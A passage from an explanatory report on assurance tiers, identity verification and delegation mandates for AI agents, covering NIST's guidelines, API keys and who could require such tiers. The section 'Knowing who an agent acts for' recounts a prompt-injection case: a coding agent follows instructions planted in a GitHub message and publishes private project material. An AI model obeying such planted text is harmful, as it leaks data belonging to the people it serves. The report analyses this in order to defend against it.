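| Immediate cancellation | A new model version; a new tool, permission or agent; changed instructions; the end of the developer's statement; a document that makes the agent follow hidden instructions; reviewers missing more than 10% of planted errors in a month |

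A single "level 2" for this agent would have hidden the most useful fact in the table, that the payment safeguards are ready but still lack proof. The agency can now see that it should pay for an assessor next, because more filters wouldn't help.

The last cancelling event is based on Hsu and colleagues' proposal to classify such an agent by how reviewers actually behave: how long they take, how often they edit or reject a draft, and whether they catch harmless errors the agency has planted. A week is too short to judge this. If the agency planted 20 errors in that time and caseworkers caught 18, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

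### Identity checks before access to a restricted model

In some places the identity levels apply to AI directly. A developer may want to offer its most capable model, or a version with looser filters, only to people it has vetted. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document to use some of its advanced models through its API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned customer to return immediately under a new name.

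The developer is the relying party and can use NIST's method almost unchanged. It would ask what an impostor could do with the model, then choose an IAL and an AAL to match. If the model could help with a serious cyberattack, the potential harm is high enough to suggest IAL3, which requires an on-site session. That would exclude most legitimate researchers abroad, so a developer might reasonably settle for IAL2 with a phishing-resistant login and closely monitor new accounts as a compensating control.

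NIST's guidelines cover individual people, so the developer still has to find out whether the applicant works for the laboratory she names. A verified identity also isn't evidence of good intentions, just as it isn't evidence that someone is entitled to a benefit. It does give investigators a name, which may deter some people.

The weak point is likely to come after the login, because software usually reaches a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI agents to tools, in which 53% relied on such keys or similar fixed tokens. It also cites a count of 28.65 million secrets newly leaked on public GitHub pages in 2025. Even if a developer checks a customer's passport, face and employer before issuing a key, the customer could accidentally publish it.

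### NIST's work on agent identity

The agency's assistant also needs its own identity, so that the claims database can distinguish its actions from a caseworker's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest give them a person's credentials. If an agent on a shared key deletes a record, the log may not show which agent did it.

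NIST took up the problem in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples with commercial products. The project would use existing standards, including SP 800-63-4, to identify agents, limit what they can do, link them to the people who delegate work to them, and log their actions.

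The paper consists largely of questions, including what strong authentication for an agent would be and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It proposes no assurance levels for agents. It also limits the first project to agents inside an organisation and leaves out outside agents from untrusted sources. A benefits agency will soon have to deal with outside agents, when claimants send their own AI agents to its website.

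The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. The second post in NIST's series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. By November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments, but the draft project description was still to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

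Ganesan has already sketched levels for one part of the problem, protecting an agent's keys. They run from 0, for keys held in ordinary software, to 3, for keys in secure hardware that also isolates the agent's code. In Ganesan's design, a person signs a mandate that lists which services the agent may use, what it may do there and when its authority ends. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second mandate can only be narrower. Otsuka and colleagues consider such chains the hardest part, because OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, handles one step of delegation well but not several. The design addresses this weakness, but nobody has fully built it yet.

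### Knowing who an agent acts for

Even a perfect agent identity would not answer the agency's main question. In 2025 someone posted a malicious message in a public project on GitHub, where programmers share code. A programmer's AI agent read the message, followed the instructions in it, and published material from private projects. The agent held a genuine token and was working for the person named in the token, so it would have passed an identity check at every step.

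Identity predicts a person's behaviour better than an AI agent's. A caseworker who has been honest for ten years will probably be honest tomorrow, and she could lose her job if she isn't. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with an agent's weights can run many copies at once, that changing its instructions changes its behaviour, and that the same input can produce different outputs. A credential can confirm which agent is calling and for whom, but a hidden instruction can still divert the agent from its task a moment later.

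A mandate limits the damage from an attacker who controls what the agent reads. Ganesan concedes that the attacker can still misuse any service the mandate allows, but the attacker cannot reach other services. An agency that knows the principal also knows whom to hold responsible. Neither the mandate nor the principal's identity is evidence of how reliably the agent does its work.

The two kinds of statement can still support each other. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank's agent handles payments that have gone wrong. Its credential points to its current Profile, so the payment system can confirm which agent is calling and what its owner has cleared it to do. When the agent tries to move money, which its Profile forbids, separate control software blocks the attempt. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

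### Who could require such tiers

Buyers could start soonest, because they need no new law. A public agency can refuse to buy a model that lacks a dated statement, and can require notice of changes as a term of the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into government procurement, with stricter ones for fields such as health and defence. The White House has shown with Login.gov that it can set identity requirements for most agencies in one memorandum. For AI, however, it would have no agreed text to cite and no equivalent of Kantara to approve assessors. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors.

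Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when things go wrong. They could charge less to cover a system with better evidence or refuse to cover one with none. Some have instead asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly. Insurers also lack a record of losses by tier. If 2% of systems in one tier caused a claim each year, and 1% in the next tier up, an insurer would need about 2,300 systems in each tier for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of the systems would have changed by then.

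Regulators can compel firms to act, but their rules don't yet fit a tier that passes from developer to deployer. In April 2026 the US banking agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. Singapore's financial regulator addressed agents in July with a reference design in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. The design governs single actions and doesn't grade the evidence for a whole system. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on those models. This documentation is the beginning of a developer's statement, but it has no tier or expiry date.

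The law is also unclear about who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law graduate writing on a law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while companies increasingly combine agents from different suppliers. If one vendor's agent misread a claimant's file and another vendor's agent stopped her payments as a result, each vendor might produce a valid statement about its own product, but neither statement would cover the handover between the two agents.
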